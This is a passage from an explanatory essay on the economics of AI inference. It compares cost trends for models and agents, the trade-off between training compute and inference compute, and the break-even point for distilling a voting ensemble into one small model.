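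The price per completed task would be more useful here, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs ten times as many. The first version of the study, from August 2026, reported a result for completed tasks, but the November revision withdrew it. In the revision, one index rises by 36% a year and another falls by 38%, and the margins of error for both include no change. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so the data can't show whether models have learned to finish tasks with fewer tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that the cost of completed work has stopped falling. Zhu cites a separate estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who tracked the lowest cost of reaching each level of performance and found that it had fallen about thirteenfold per year since 2023.

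| What the estimate follows | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest models for a given benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Cheapest way to complete tasks at a given level | since 2023 | about 13 times cheaper |
| List price per token of all models, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% cheaper |
| Leading models at the time | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times more expensive |

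These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a buyer who switches to the best offer every few months saves far more than the average listed price suggests. But they lead to different advice. Suppose a group of cheap models does a job at half the price of a larger model. If the price of the larger model's quality falls fivefold a year, a single model will match the group's present price in about five months. At Zhu's rate, that will take 16 months. The group will also get cheaper in the meantime, but engineers have to build and test it first, and five months may be too short for the savings to cover the cost of that work.

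Falling prices also raise the number of tasks needed to recover the cost of training. If the 2-cent difference in the earlier example shrinks fivefold each year, a developer needs about 40 billion tasks per year to recover the $500 million. With fewer, the developer never recovers it, however long the larger model stays in service.

### Does the cost of inference persist?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them use longer outputs, which users pay for on every task. From the chart that accompanied OpenAI's o1, he estimated that 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and that training alone would need 10,000 times more compute for the same gain. Extra inference would therefore be cheaper for a single hard problem, but training could still be cheaper for a task that people repeat billions of times.

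Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference must be paid for on every use, but argues that this cost does not stay high. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Total cost fell only threefold, which implies that each token cost almost three times as much. In this case, the better model was still cheaper because it needed far fewer tokens.

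Epoch AI also considers the estimate of 10,000 too uncertain to rely on, because OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and because better reinforcement learning methods can make the curve considerably steeper. Both objections seem right, so it remains unknown how much of one kind of spending would replace a given amount of the other.

### What agents cost per hour of work

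In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord compares agents with the people they might replace by dividing the cost of a task at an agent's 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. He read the figures for several agents from a METR chart that shows how their time horizons grow with spending.

At the task length where each was cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it fails half the time, so each success costs twice as much even if spotting the failures is free. Ord concludes that hourly costs are probably rising as horizons grow. He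 warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

These diminishing returns are the best economic argument for dividing work. By Ord's figures, a two-hour task costs about $240 with GPT-5, and a 45-minute task about $10. If someone could split the long task into three pieces of at most 45 minutes, the same $240 would buy eight attempts at each piece. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, and a perfect checker were available for free, the chance of completing all three pieces would be 98.8%, compared with 50% for the single long attempt.

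Real savings would be much smaller, because attempts at the same piece tend to fail together, checks cost money and many two-hour tasks can't be divided cleanly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a measure that could settle such comparisons, called the affordable time horizon. It is the longest task that a model has a better than even chance of completing for less than a set fraction (from 1/4 down to 1/32) of what a person would cost. For a group of models, the measure would include the cost of every discarded attempt and every check.

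### Turning votes into training data

Developers can also use distillation to pay for many calls once, during training, instead of on every task. In distillation, they train a model to imitate the output of a more expensive system, which may be a larger model or a group of small ones. With a group, the developer has it attempt many tasks, keeps the answers that win the vote or pass the checker, and trains one small model on them. If this works, a single call to that model gives much of the accuracy that used to require many calls.

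The break-even formula applies here too, with much smaller numbers. Suppose a vote of ten calls costs 2 cents per task, a single call to the distilled model costs 0.2 cents, and collecting the answers and training the model costs $50,000. The developer saves 1.8 cents per task and recovers the $50,000 after about 2.8 million tasks. An ordinary company could reach that volume, but not 25 billion tasks.

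Distillation makes it hard to tell whether a model's reliability comes from many cheap calls or from a larger model. Snell and colleagues expected developers to train models on the results of extra computation and repeat the process. They had already done some of this by training PaLM 2 to revise its answers, using examples selected from many of its own samples. Epoch AI names distillation from the reasoning of leading models as one cause of falling prices. Some of the models that a buyer might put into a vote are therefore cheap and capable because somebody else paid for a larger one. If developers stopped training larger models, buyers would lose this source of better cheap models.

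The method also preserves errors. If the group usually gives the same wrong answer to a certain kind of question, the new model learns that answer. If a checker accepts faulty programs, the new model learns to write programs with those faults. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so a test on familiar questions can overstate the saving. To make the distilled model more reliable than the group, a developer needs information the group lacked, such as better tests or human corrections, and has to include its cost in the comparison.
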